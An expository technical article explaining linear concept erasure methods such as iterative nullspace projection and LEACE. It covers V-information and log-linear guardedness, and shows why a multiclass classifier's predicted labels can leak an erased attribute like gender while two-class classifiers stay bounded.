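# Log-linear guardedness and leakage through multiclass classifiers

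## Erasing a concept and then training a classifier

Concept erasure removes a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a neural network computes internally. A language model turns a text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and simple statistical models can predict a good deal from them, including the grammar of the text and the gender of the person it describes. Linear concept erasure is popular because it is tractable and lends itself to formal guarantees. It aims to edit the vectors so that no linear model can predict the concept from them better than it could by ignoring them. Log-linear guardedness is this condition stated for log-linear models, which include logistic regression.

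People who erase a concept usually go on to train a classifier on the edited vectors, hoping that its decisions will also be free of the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell describe their paper *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022, published at ACL in July 2023) as the first theoretical study of whether this works. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a log-linear classifier with two classes cannot recover the erased concept. With three or more classes, however, they showed that for some data they could construct a classifier whose predicted labels reveal the concept almost entirely.

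### The pipeline

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) includes a short professional biography from the web. It describes a man with 25 years of experience, an affiliation with a medical centre and a specialty in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The correct profession label is dentist, and the paper considers surgeon and accountant as alternatives. BERT, a language model from Google, converts such a text into a vector X of several hundred numbers. Since the text contains "he" and "his", X very likely encodes the man's gender as well as his profession.

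The rest of the pipeline consists of an eraser, the erased representation, a downstream classifier and a reader. The eraser, h, takes X and returns an edited vector. Erasers could be useful in hiring and loan approval, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave in *Null It Out* as examples of decisions that should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Their eraser, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It then removes the direction the classifier used by projecting every vector onto the subspace where the classifier's weights always give zero. It repeats both steps with a new classifier on what remains, and stops when no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. For the BERT vectors of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers.

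The eraser outputs the erased representation, h(X). A company might store or share h(X) so that other teams can train any classifiers they like without handling the original vectors. Researchers who study language models feed h(X) to the rest of the network and check whether the network's behaviour changes, to find out whether it was using the concept.

The downstream classifier takes h(X) and outputs a profession, Ŷ. A recruitment site could use the label to match people with vacancies.

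The last component is the reader, a second model that predicts gender from Ŷ without any other information about the biography. An auditor would build a reader to check that the pipeline does what its owner claims, and someone who had obtained the labels would build one to infer the genders.

A probe is a model trained to predict gender directly from h(X). Linear erasure is designed to keep a linear probe from doing better than it would without the vector. A reader might still predict gender better with the profession label than without it, because linear erasure does not remove all information about gender from the vector. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran iterative nullspace projection on a set of word vectors in 2020, the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance, but a neural network with a single hidden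 layer still got 85.0% right. Whether a reader can use the remaining information depends on what the downstream classifier does with the vector.

A classifier can also leak information without being designed to. If most of the nurses in the data are women and most of the surgeons are men, a correct profession label is evidence about gender, so the predictions of any accurate classifier will also carry some of that evidence.

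### Scores, probabilities and labels

The probes, the downstream classifier and the reader in the 2022 paper are all log-linear models, so it is worth going through what such a model computes. Each class k has a vector of weights, $\theta_k$, and a constant, $\phi_k$. The model's score for that class is

$$s_k = \theta_k^\top h(x) + \phi_k,$$

a weighted sum of the entries of the vector plus a constant. Functions of this form are called affine, and the scores themselves are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

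$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If the scores are 2 for dentist, 1 for surgeon and 0 for accountant, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model is called "log-linear" because taking the logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities cancels the exponentials and leaves $s_i - s_j$, which is again affine in the vector. When there are only two classes, this one difference determines both probabilities, and the model is ordinary logistic regression.

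The classifier's predicted class is the argmax, the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the argmax of the logits is the same class. In the 2022 paper, Ŷ is only this label, for example "dentist", without its probability of 0.67.

A label still packs in more than it may seem to. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a log-linear model's preference between any two given classes rests on a single direction in the space, the difference between the two weight vectors. With the constants included, dentist beats surgeon exactly when

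$$(\theta_{\text{dentist}} - \theta_{\text{surgeon}})^\top h(x) + (\phi_{\text{dentist}} - \phi_{\text{surgeon}}) > 0.$$

Each comparison between two classes is therefore linear. But the biography dataset has 28 professions, so the predicted profession must score higher than each of the other 27. Anyone who knows the prediction knows the outcome of all 27 comparisons, whereas with two classes there is only one.

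The reader is also a log-linear model, so it needs numbers as input. The predicted class is usually one-hot encoded as a list with one position per class, with a 1 at the predicted class and 0 everywhere else. With the three professions above, "dentist" becomes (1, 0, 0) and "accountant" becomes (0, 0, 1). An affine score on this list is the weight at the position of the 1 plus a constant, so the reader can assign any probability of "male" to each profession separately. If the professions were instead numbered 1, 2, 3, an affine score could only rise steadily or fall steadily along the numbering, so the reader could not rate both ends of the list as mostly male and the middle as mostly female.

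### Counting leakage in bits

How much does a label reveal? Information theory measures this through entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity before one observes it:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, because each of its two outcomes has probability ½ and log₂ ½ = −1. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. In the running example, Z is gender, with two values, so there is at most 1 bit to find out about it, and less if the data are unbalanced.

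Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that an observation removes. For the profession label,

$$I(\hat Y; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid \hat Y),$$

where the last term is the entropy of gender that remains, on average, once one knows the label. To go back to the fair coin: suppose somebody tosses it out of sight and then sends a signal, A or B, each half of the time. If A always means heads and B always means tails, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the signal has nothing to do with the coin it is 0. Now let A mean heads three times in four, and B tails three times in four. The remaining entropy is about 0.81 bits, so the signal is worth just 0.19 bits, although a person who goes by it will guess the coin correctly 75% of the time. A leakage figure that looks small in bits can go with a reader that is right uncomfortably often.

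Mutual information also gives the best reason to expect the reader to fail. The classifier computes Ŷ from h(X) alone, and by a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, processing a vector cannot increase its mutual information with anything. If an eraser reduced the mutual information between h(X) and gender to zero, no later classifier could leak gender, whatever its form or number of classes. Linear erasure has a much weaker goal, as the small neural network's 85.0% shows. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore measured leakage in 2022 with V-information, a relative of mutual information that counts only what a given family of predictors can extract. The data-processing inequality does not in general hold for V-information, so a log-linear reader may be able to extract information about gender from the label that no log-linear probe could extract from the vector.

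### The argument that a linear layer is safe

Earlier work assumed the opposite, most clearly Ravfogel and colleagues' *Null It Out*. It describes a classification network as an encoder followed by a final linear layer, W, and claims that if gender (Z) is linearly guarded in the inputs to W, then W "will have no knowledge ..." when it makes its prediction. Its method for fair classification therefore trains the network as usual, applies the eraser to the encoder's output, freezes everything but the last layer, and refits that layer on the erased vectors. Because the refitted layer is trained only on guarded vectors, the paper concludes that it "cannot take Z into account when making its predictions".

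They warned that the method does not protect against non-linear classifiers, that the user still has to verify the result, and that obliviousness as they define it does not amount to the usual fairness criteria. But they counted a profession classifier with 28 classes as linear, so they took their claim to cover it.

Amnesic probing, the research use of erasure mentioned above, relies on the same idea. In *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's final representations, fed the result to the layer that predicts words, and compared accuracy before and after. When the model could see the word it had to predict, erasing coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases begin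 barely changed accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. They concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words and does not use phrase boundaries at that stage of the network.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) never states outright that the output layer cannot recover what the eraser removed, but its conclusion about phrase boundaries depends on this premise. Unchanged accuracy shows that the layer did not use a property only if the erasure put that property beyond the layer's reach. The finding about parts of speech is more secure because the behaviour changed. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the premise in the slides for a February 2021 talk at Google Research, where they explained that they began with the top of the network because the eraser removes linear information and the "last layer is only multiplied by a matrix". Jacovi and colleagues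 drew the same inference in a footnote, but were more careful about its scope. They wrote that unchanged behaviour after an erasure can only indicate that the final layer did not use the concept, and that an earlier layer may still have used it.

Ravfogel and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that previous work relied on the assumption "implicitly or explicitly". This is a fair description, since the assumption is explicit in *Null It Out* and in the slides, and implicit in the amnesic probing paper. They were also correcting themselves, as Ravfogel and Goldberg had co-written all three of the earlier papers.

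Half of the old argument is sound. Suppose the reader could see the logits, and formed from them an affine score of its own, with weights $a_k$ and a constant b. Writing the logits out gives

$$\sum_k a_k s_k + b = \Big(\sum_k a_k\theta_k\Big)^{\!\top} h(x) + \sum_k a_k\phi_k + b,$$

which is one more affine score on h(x). A linear probe could have computed it directly, and the eraser has already made such probes useless. The number of classes makes no difference here, so a linear reader gets no further with the logits of a language model's whole vocabulary than with those of three professions.

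However, the reader in the pipeline receives the classifier's label, not its logits. The classifier chooses the label with the largest logit and discards everything else about the logits. This step is nonlinear, and the 2022 paper locates the flaw there.

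## What a linear erasure certificate states

What a classifier's argmax can recover depends on what the eraser left in h(X). A linear certificate guarantees that, under a specified loss, no affine predictor does better on the erased vectors than one that ignores them. The choice of loss matters because a representation can have a perfect certificate in log loss while a simple linear rule still predicts gender correctly 95% of the time.

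### Information that a given family of models can use

Mutual information counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from a vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this observer with one that must predict with a model from a fixed family V. Each model f in V takes either an input or the empty input ∅ and returns a probability for every possible answer. For erasure, the input is the erased vector and the answer is the concept Z.

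The V-entropy of the concept is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach without seeing the vector, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h(X)) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[h(X)](Z)\big].$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value that models in the family attain or come arbitrarily close to. The log loss on one example is 1 bit if the model gave the true answer a probability of ½, and 0 if it gave it a probability of 1. V-information is the difference between the two entropies,

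$$I_{\mathcal V}(h(X) \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h(X)),$$

or the number of bits per example that the best model in the family saves by looking at the vector. The arrow is there because, unlike mutual information, V-information has a direction. Predicting gender from a vector and predicting a vector from gender are different tasks and can differ in difficulty.

Xu and colleagues place one condition on the family V, which they call optional ignorance. If some model in V outputs a distribution P, then V must also contain a model that outputs P for every input, including the empty input. Without this condition, V-information could be negative. For example, if every model in the family had to give the input a weight of exactly 1, and the input were pure noise, every model would do worse with the input than without it. Log-linear models meet the condition because their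 weights can all be set to zero, so that the constants alone produce P.

Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever the vector and the concept are independent. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only log-linear models, V-information is at most the mutual information. The starting entropy is the same, because a constant can always match the concept's base rate, but the best log-linear model may predict the concept from the vector less well than the best model of any kind. One can estimate V-information by training a logistic regression to predict the concept from the vector and subtracting its loss from the concept's entropy.

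### Guardedness, in theory and on a dataset

Ravfogel and colleagues say that an eraser h ε-guards the representation against Z, with respect to a family V, if

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

Suppose half of the people in the data are women, so the entropy of gender is 1 bit. With ε = 0.01, no model in the family V can get its average loss down to 0.99 bits. Log-linear guardedness is the case in which V is the family of log-linear models.

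The definition depends on the family as much as on ε. Xu and colleagues tested how far protection against one family carries over to another, using three datasets common in fairness research (Adult, German and Heritage). They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network and then attacked the features with other types. The features usually leaked least to the type of network they had been trained against.

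The definition above refers to the true distribution of vectors and concepts, which nobody has. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an empirical version, which computes the same quantity on a finite dataset as if the dataset were the whole population. This is the version that people can check in practice, and it does not automatically extend to new data. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the two. If every log-probability that the models can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the empirical figure for N examples is within

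$$4\,\mathfrak R_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true one, where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink with the square root of N, so four times as much data halves the bound. An unrestricted log-linear model can push a probability as close to 0 as it likes, however, so the bound applies only to a family with some cap on its weights. Ravfogel and colleagues leave precise bounds for their own setting to future work.

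### Why equal means are enough

Training probes can't confirm a certificate, because a better probe might exist. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that this search is unnecessary, because a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every value of the concept has the same mean vector. For gender, the average vector of the women's biographies must equal the average vector of the men's.

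Their definition of linear guardedness is broader than the one based on V-information. It covers every non-negative loss that is convex in the predictor's scores, so the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Log loss (as a function of the logits), squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex in this sense. The benchmark is the trivially attainable loss, the lowest loss a constant prediction can reach.

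The proof that equal means suffice takes a few lines. Let $\eta(x) = b + Wx$ be any affine predictor, L any convex loss, and μ the mean of all the erased vectors. Split the expected loss by the value of the concept:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\eta(h(X)), Z)\big] = \sum_z p(z)\, \mathbb E\big[L(\eta(h(X)), z) \mid Z = z\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, which is the property of convex functions just described, replacing the scores within each group by their average can only lower the loss:

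$$\ge \sum_z p(z)\, L\big(\mathbb E[\eta(h(X)) \mid Z = z],\, z\big).$$

Since η is affine, the average score of a group is the score of the group's average vector:

$$= \sum_z p(z)\, L\big(b + W\,\mathbb E[h(X) \mid Z = z],\, z\big).$$

All the groups have the same mean μ, so this is

$$= \sum_z p(z)\, L(b + W\mu,\, z).$$

The last line is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b + W\mu$ for every input. So for any affine predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

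Belrose and colleagues prove the converse from log loss alone. Start from the best constant predictor, which gives each value i of the concept its base rate $p_i$, and ask whether a small change to the weights would help. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the weights for value i is, up to a constant factor,

$$p_i\,\big(\mathbb E[h(X)] - \mathbb E[h(X) \mid Z = i]\big).$$

If the mean for value i differs from the overall mean, this derivative is not zero, and a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. So if the log loss cannot be lowered, the means must be equal, and then no other convex loss can be lowered either. Log-linear V-information is therefore exactly zero if and only if the means are equal.

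The same expression, with its sign reversed, is the covariance between the vector and an indicator that is 1 when Z = i and 0 otherwise. The means are therefore equal if and only if every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the indicator for every value of the concept. This makes equality easy to check, because computing a covariance matrix doesn't require training a probe.

### The LEACE eraser

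Zero covariance also shows how to build an eraser. Write $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the matrix of covariances between the original vector and the indicators of the concept. An affine eraser $r(x) = Px + b$ gives a linearly guarded representation exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

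$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb E[X]).$$

In this formula W is a whitening matrix, not a predictor's weight matrix as it was earlier. It rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. LEACE subtracts the mean from x, whitens the result, and keeps only the part in the directions that covary with the concept. It then undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original x.

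For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \frac{\beta^\top (x - \mathbb E[X])}{\beta^\top d}\; d, \qquad \beta = \Sigma_{XX}^{+}\, d,$$

where d is the difference between the two group means and $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The number $\beta^\top(x - \mathbb E[X])$ is, up to scale, how far a least-squares regression would place this person towards one gender. LEACE moves the vector along the line between the two means by just enough to cancel it.

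An example in the paper's appendix uses vectors with two entries. The first entry is +1 or −1 at random, the concept is independently +1 or −1, and the second entry is their sum. Setting the second entry to zero erases the concept but changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, so that (1, 2) and (1, 0) both become (1, 1). This erases the concept just as completely but changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of only 1, because the second entry keeps the part unrelated to the concept.

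The difference is much larger on real representations. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat majority guessing, whereas LEACE removed 17. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction from the whitened data for a binary concept such as gender. The two groups can still differ in every other way, including how widely their vectors spread around the shared mean.

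### Log loss and accuracy

Most people judge a probe by its accuracy, which the definitions so far do not mention. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore give a second version of guardedness. The V-accuracy $A_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h(X))$ is the largest share of correct guesses that any model in the family can achieve, where a model's guess is the value to which it gives the highest probability. $A_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the share for the best constant guess. The eraser ε-guards in terms of accuracy if

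$$A_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h(X)) - A_{\mathcal V}(Z) < \varepsilon,$$

and again there is an empirical version for a finite dataset. With two values, a constant guess is right at least half of the time, so the gain can be at most ½.

Ravfogel and colleagues use a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of ½ + Δ to show why log loss and accuracy can disagree. On balanced data with Δ = 0.01, its log loss is about 0.971 bits, less than 0.03 bits lower than if it ignored the vector. Yet its accuracy is 100%, because the correct answer always gets the higher probability, 0.51 against 0.49.

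The example is correct about that one model, but it does not show a representation that is guarded in log loss and unguarded in accuracy. V-information uses the best model in the family, and an ordinary log-linear family contains a far better one. Multiplying the example model's weights and constants by 100 raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to about 0.98 and lowers the log loss to 0.03 bits. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows. Perfect linear accuracy on balanced data therefore means a V-information of one bit, unless something limits the size of the weights.

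The equal-means theorem makes it easy to construct a case in which the certificate holds in log loss but not in accuracy. Let the representation be a single number. Half of the people are women, all at 0. The other half are men, with nine in ten at −1 and one in ten at 9. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the log-linear V-information is exactly zero, the best possible value for the log-loss certificate. But the rule "male if the number is below −½" is right about every woman and nine men in ten, so its accuracy is 95%. If instead one man in a thousand were at 999 and the rest at −1, the means would still be equal and the rule would be right 99.95% of the time.

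Logistic regression does not find this rule. A log-linear model that gives "male" a higher probability as the number falls must give it a lower probability as the number rises, so it does badly on the one man at 9. For small weights, the added loss on him cancels the gain on the nine at −1, and for larger weights it exceeds the gain. Accuracy, however, counts a mistake at 9 the same as any other. The share of wrong guesses is not a convex function of the score, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it.

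Descriptions of LEACE often don't specify which linear classifiers the theorem covers. Belrose and colleagues write in their abstract that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", and *MANCE* (2026) describes it as "leaving no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy". The theorem supports neither claim if "linear classifier" includes any rule with a linear boundary. Both claims are much closer to the truth for classifiers trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks people. In the example with men at −1 and 9, a randomly chosen woman has a higher number than a randomly chosen man 90% of the time, although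 the group means are equal.

The two versions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose 90% of the people are men, and a yes-or-no feature splits the data into two halves, one 98% male and the other 82% male. "Male" is the best guess in both halves, so the feature doesn't improve accuracy. It still reduces log loss by about 0.06 bits, because a model can assign "male" a higher probability in one half than in the other.

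On balanced data, this second kind of disagreement disappears when the accuracy gain is exactly zero. Every linear threshold must then split women and men in the same proportions, so by the Cramér–Wold theorem the two groups have identical distributions, and no model could find any information about gender. LEACE does not aim to make the distributions identical, and measurements on real data can never show that the gain is exactly zero.

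### Average scores and final decisions

Belrose and colleagues also state that the means are equal if and only if every linear classifier "exhibits statistical parity" with respect to the concept. In fairness research, statistical parity usually means that a classifier gives each decision to the same share of each group. If LEACE guaranteed that, a recruiter could apply it to the vectors and know that any linear model would shortlist women and men at equal rates.

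Their Appendix C proves something weaker. It defines parity for a function f as $\mathbb E[f(X) \mid Z = z] = \mathbb E[f(X)]$ for every z, and proves it for scores of the form $f(x) = b + Wx$. The average score is the same for women and men because their means are equal. The theorem does not cover the decision a classifier makes by comparing a score with a threshold or choosing the largest of several scores. In the example with the men at −1 and 9, the average score is 0 for both groups, but the threshold at −½ labels 90% of the men and none of the women as male.

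### A probe with many classes and a reader of labels

The certificate also covers a softmax probe that predicts a concept with three or more values, such as the 18 part-of-speech tags, directly from h(X). For the tags, the probe computes 18 affine scores, and the softmax is part of the log loss, which is convex in those scores. The proof above holds for any number of classes. After a perfect LEACE erasure of the tags, a softmax probe for them can do no better in log loss than always predicting the base rates.

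When a reader uses another classifier's output instead, its score is affine in the one-hot code of the profession label Ŷ. That code is not an affine function of h(X), so the third step of the proof, which replaced a group's average score with the score of its average vector, is no longer valid. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge a closely related case in a footnote. They write that the softmax probabilities of a multiclass classifier can leak the concept to a second classifier stacked on top, but that "this setup is not linear", which is why it does not contradict their theorem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also distinguishes the guarantee for linear predictors under convex losses from what a downstream model might infer indirectly.

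The theorem does give the right condition for the reader if one applies it to the label in place of the vector. The mean of the one-hot codes within a group is simply a list of how often each profession occurs among that group's predictions. A log-linear reader learns nothing from the labels exactly when these lists are the same for women and men, that is, when the label is independent of gender. Equal means of h(X) do not ensure this. And because the reader can give each profession whatever probability of "male" it likes, its V-information is the full mutual information between the label and gender:

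$$I_{\mathcal V}(\hat Y \to Z) = I(\hat Y; Z).$$

### Why processing can create usable information

The chain from gender to the label is

$$Z \to h(X) \to \hat Y.$$

Once h(X) is known, Ŷ depends on nothing else that has to do with gender. (Ravfogel and colleagues print the chain as X → Ŷ → Z, but the argument needs the order given here.) One can split the information that h(X) and Ŷ jointly carry about gender in two ways:

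$$I(h(X); Z) + I(\hat Y; Z \mid h(X)) = I(\hat Y; Z) + I(h(X); Z \mid \hat Y).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because Ŷ adds no information about Z once h(X) is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. This leaves the data-processing inequality, $I(\hat Y; Z) \le I(h(X); Z)$.

The corresponding argument for V-information combines the function t that turns h(X) into Ŷ with a reader r that predicts gender from Ŷ. Applying t and then r predicts gender from h(X) with the same loss as r. If this combined predictor belongs to V, the best model in V must do at least as well on h(X), and the inequality holds. This is always the case when V contains every function. But when V contains only log-linear models, applying a log-linear r after t usually does not give a log-linear model, so r may predict gender better than every probe.

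Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message and knows the public key used to encrypt it could recover the original text with unlimited computing power. Decrypting the message therefore adds no mutual information with anything one might want to predict, such as the message's topic. But ordinary language-processing models can predict the topic from the plain text and hardly at all from the encrypted text, so if V is a family of such models, decryption raises V-information from almost zero to a substantial amount. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

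A simpler operation, such as squaring, can have the same effect as decryption. In the example with women at 0 and men at −1 or 9, squaring leaves the women at 0 and moves the men to 1 and 81, so a threshold at ½ separates the groups perfectly. The log-linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

For a reader of labels, the two results combine into

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\hat Y \to Z) = I(\hat Y; Z) \le I(h(X); Z).$$

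The mutual information that the eraser left in the vector, which may be almost all of the original amount, thus limits leakage through the label, rather than the V-information that it removed. How much leaks depends on which functions t a log-linear classifier can compute. For two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues restrict the family to discretized log-linear models, which output only two probabilities, so that the combined predictor stays in that family.

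## Why a two-class classifier can be safe, and when it is not

A two-class classifier draws one flat boundary through the space of erased vectors, and its label shows only which side a vector falls on. Someone guessing gender from the label can guess the same gender for both sides or a different gender for each. The first guess ignores the vector, and the second is a linear rule that a probe could apply to h(X) directly. So if no linear rule predicts gender from h(X), the label should not help predict it either.

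*Linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), an early version of their paper, turned this argument into a proof. The result became Theorem 3.2 of the later version, and Ravfogel and colleagues say in the abstract that it holds "under certain assumptions". The most important assumption is that the representation is guarded against predictors that make a hard decision. The theorem fails if the representation is instead guarded against ordinary logistic regression, which most linear erasers are built to defeat.

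### Models with only two outputs

An ordinary logistic model can output any probability between 0 and 1. A δ-discretized model computes the same probability, $p = \sigma(\theta^\top h(x) + \phi)$ with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and then replaces it with one of two fixed values:

$$\rho_\delta(p) = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac12,\\ 1-\delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All models in the family $\mathcal V^\delta$ share the same δ but can have any weights and constant. With δ = 0.9, a model gives "male" a probability of 0.9 for every vector on one side of its boundary and 0.1 for every vector on the other, regardless of distance from the boundary.

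This changes what log loss measures. Every model in the family is equally confident in every guess, so its loss depends only on how often it is wrong. If δ is above ½ and the model is wrong on a share e of the people, its average loss is

$$-\log_2 \delta + e\,\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The same formula holds for the best constant guess. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$I_{\mathcal V^\delta}(h(X) \to Z) = \big(A_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h(X)) - A_{\mathcal V}(Z)\big)\,\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

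V-information for discretized models is therefore proportional to the accuracy gain from the previous section. The paper treats the two separately and does not give this formula. At δ = 0.9, each percentage point of accuracy gain corresponds to about 0.03 bits.

The total can exceed 1 bit even for a balanced concept, because a model that has to answer 0.9 or 0.1 is overconfident when it ignores the vector, which raises its baseline loss to 1.74 bits. In the early version, Ravfogel and colleagues instead subtract the loss from the ordinary entropy of Z. The theorem holds with either baseline, but the meaning of ε changes. For a balanced concept, that entropy is 1 bit, and with δ = 0.9 a linear rule that is right 75% of the time scores only 0.06 bits, so a small ε would not rule it out.

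### Two decisions that amount to one

Lemma A.1 is the core of the proof. It states that when a two-class classifier is followed by a reader from $\mathcal V^\delta$, some model in $\mathcal V^\delta$ applied directly to h(X) gives the same output as the two together.

Write the classifier's label as $\tau(\theta^\top h(x) + \phi)$, where τ is 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. The reader computes $\sigma(\alpha\tau + \beta)$ from it and discretizes the result. Since τ takes only two values, so does the reader's probability before discretization. It is $a = \sigma(\beta)$ when the label is 0 and $b = \sigma(\alpha + \beta)$ when the label is 1. Discretization keeps only whether a and b are above or below ½, which leaves four cases:

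| a (label 0) | b (label 1) | Reader's final output | Single model with the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| above ½ | below ½ | δ for label 0, 1 − δ for label 1 | weights −θ, constant −φ |
| below ½ | above ½ | 1 − δ for label 0, δ for label 1 | weights θ, constant φ |
| above ½ | above ½ | always δ | zero weights, positive constant |
| below ½ | below ½ | always 1 − δ | zero weights, negative constant |

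(This part of the printed proof has sign errors that do not affect the result, and the table corrects them.) The lemma also assumes that no vector has a score of exactly 0, because τ and $\rho_\delta$ put such a vector on different sides. On a finite dataset, this assumption is not restrictive, because a tiny change to the constant φ removes any zero scores without altering any other decision.

The lemma shows that the family is closed under composition: a two-class decision followed by a reader from $\mathcal V^\delta$ is again a member of $\mathcal V^\delta$. This is the condition under which the data-processing inequality holds for V-information, so the best model on h(X) does at least as well as the best reader:

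$$H_{\mathcal V^\delta}(Z \mid h(X)) \le H_{\mathcal V^\delta}(Z \mid \hat Y).$$

Subtracting both sides from $H_{\mathcal V^\delta}(Z)$ reverses the inequality. If h ε-guards the representation with respect to $\mathcal V^\delta$, then

$$I_{\mathcal V^\delta}(\hat Y \to Z) \le I_{\mathcal V^\delta}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

Ordinary log-linear models are not closed under composition, even with two classes. An ordinary logistic model that takes the classifier's predicted label as input can output 0.9 for one label and 0.1 for the other. As a function of h(x), this output is a step between two flat levels. A single logistic model on h(x) can produce a sharp step only by using very large weights, which push its two levels towards 1 and 0, so every mistake incurs a very large log loss. No logistic probe on h(x) can therefore reproduce a sharp step between 0.1 and 0.9.

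In the early version, Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at a reader that sees the classifier's probability instead of its label. Such a reader computes $\sigma(\beta\,\sigma(s) + \gamma)$, where s is the classifier's affine score. Setting this equal to some level c and solving for s gives

$$s = \log\frac{D}{1-D}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{c}{1-c} - \gamma\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a constant, so the reader's boundary is flat and parallel to the classifier's. If D is outside the range from 0 to 1, the classifier's probability never reaches it, and the reader makes the same guess for everybody. So a reader that has to make a hard guess can do no better with a two-class classifier's probability than a linear rule could with h(X). But the composed function is not a logistic function of h(x), even though its boundary is linear, and this difference matters when we measure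 log loss.

### How far the groups can differ

A recruiter is more likely to ask how often women and men get each label than how many bits the label carries. Ravfogel and colleagues measure this with the independence gap,

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sum_y \big|P(\hat Y = y \mid Z = \top) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Z = \bot)\big|,$$

which is 0 when both groups receive every label at the same rate and 2 when they never receive the same label. Proposition 4.4 states that if the concept is balanced, and h ε-guards the representation in terms of accuracy, then the gap for any two-class log-linear classifier is at most 4ε.

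Their proof takes well over a page of the appendix, but three lines are enough. Let $q_\top$ and $q_\bot$ be the rates at which the two groups receive label 1, and suppose that $q_\top$ is the larger (otherwise swap the labels). The rule "guess ⊤ when the label is 1" is a linear threshold on h(X), so guardedness limits its accuracy:

$$\tfrac12 q_\top + \tfrac12(1 - q_\bot) < \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

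$$q_\top - q_\bot < 2\varepsilon$$

$$\mathrm{GAP} = 2\,(q_\top - q_\bot) < 4\varepsilon.$$

The last line doubles the difference because the rates for label 0 differ by the same amount in the other direction. With ε = 0.02, the rates at which women and men receive each label differ by less than 4 percentage points.

The converse also holds. If some threshold predicts the concept with accuracy ½ + ε, the classifier using it has a gap of exactly 4ε. On balanced data, guardedness in terms of accuracy is thus the same condition as approximate statistical parity for all two-class linear classifiers. This condition also limits leakage to every reader, discretized or not, because by a standard inequality the mutual information between a label and a balanced concept is at most half the gap, which is 2ε bits here.

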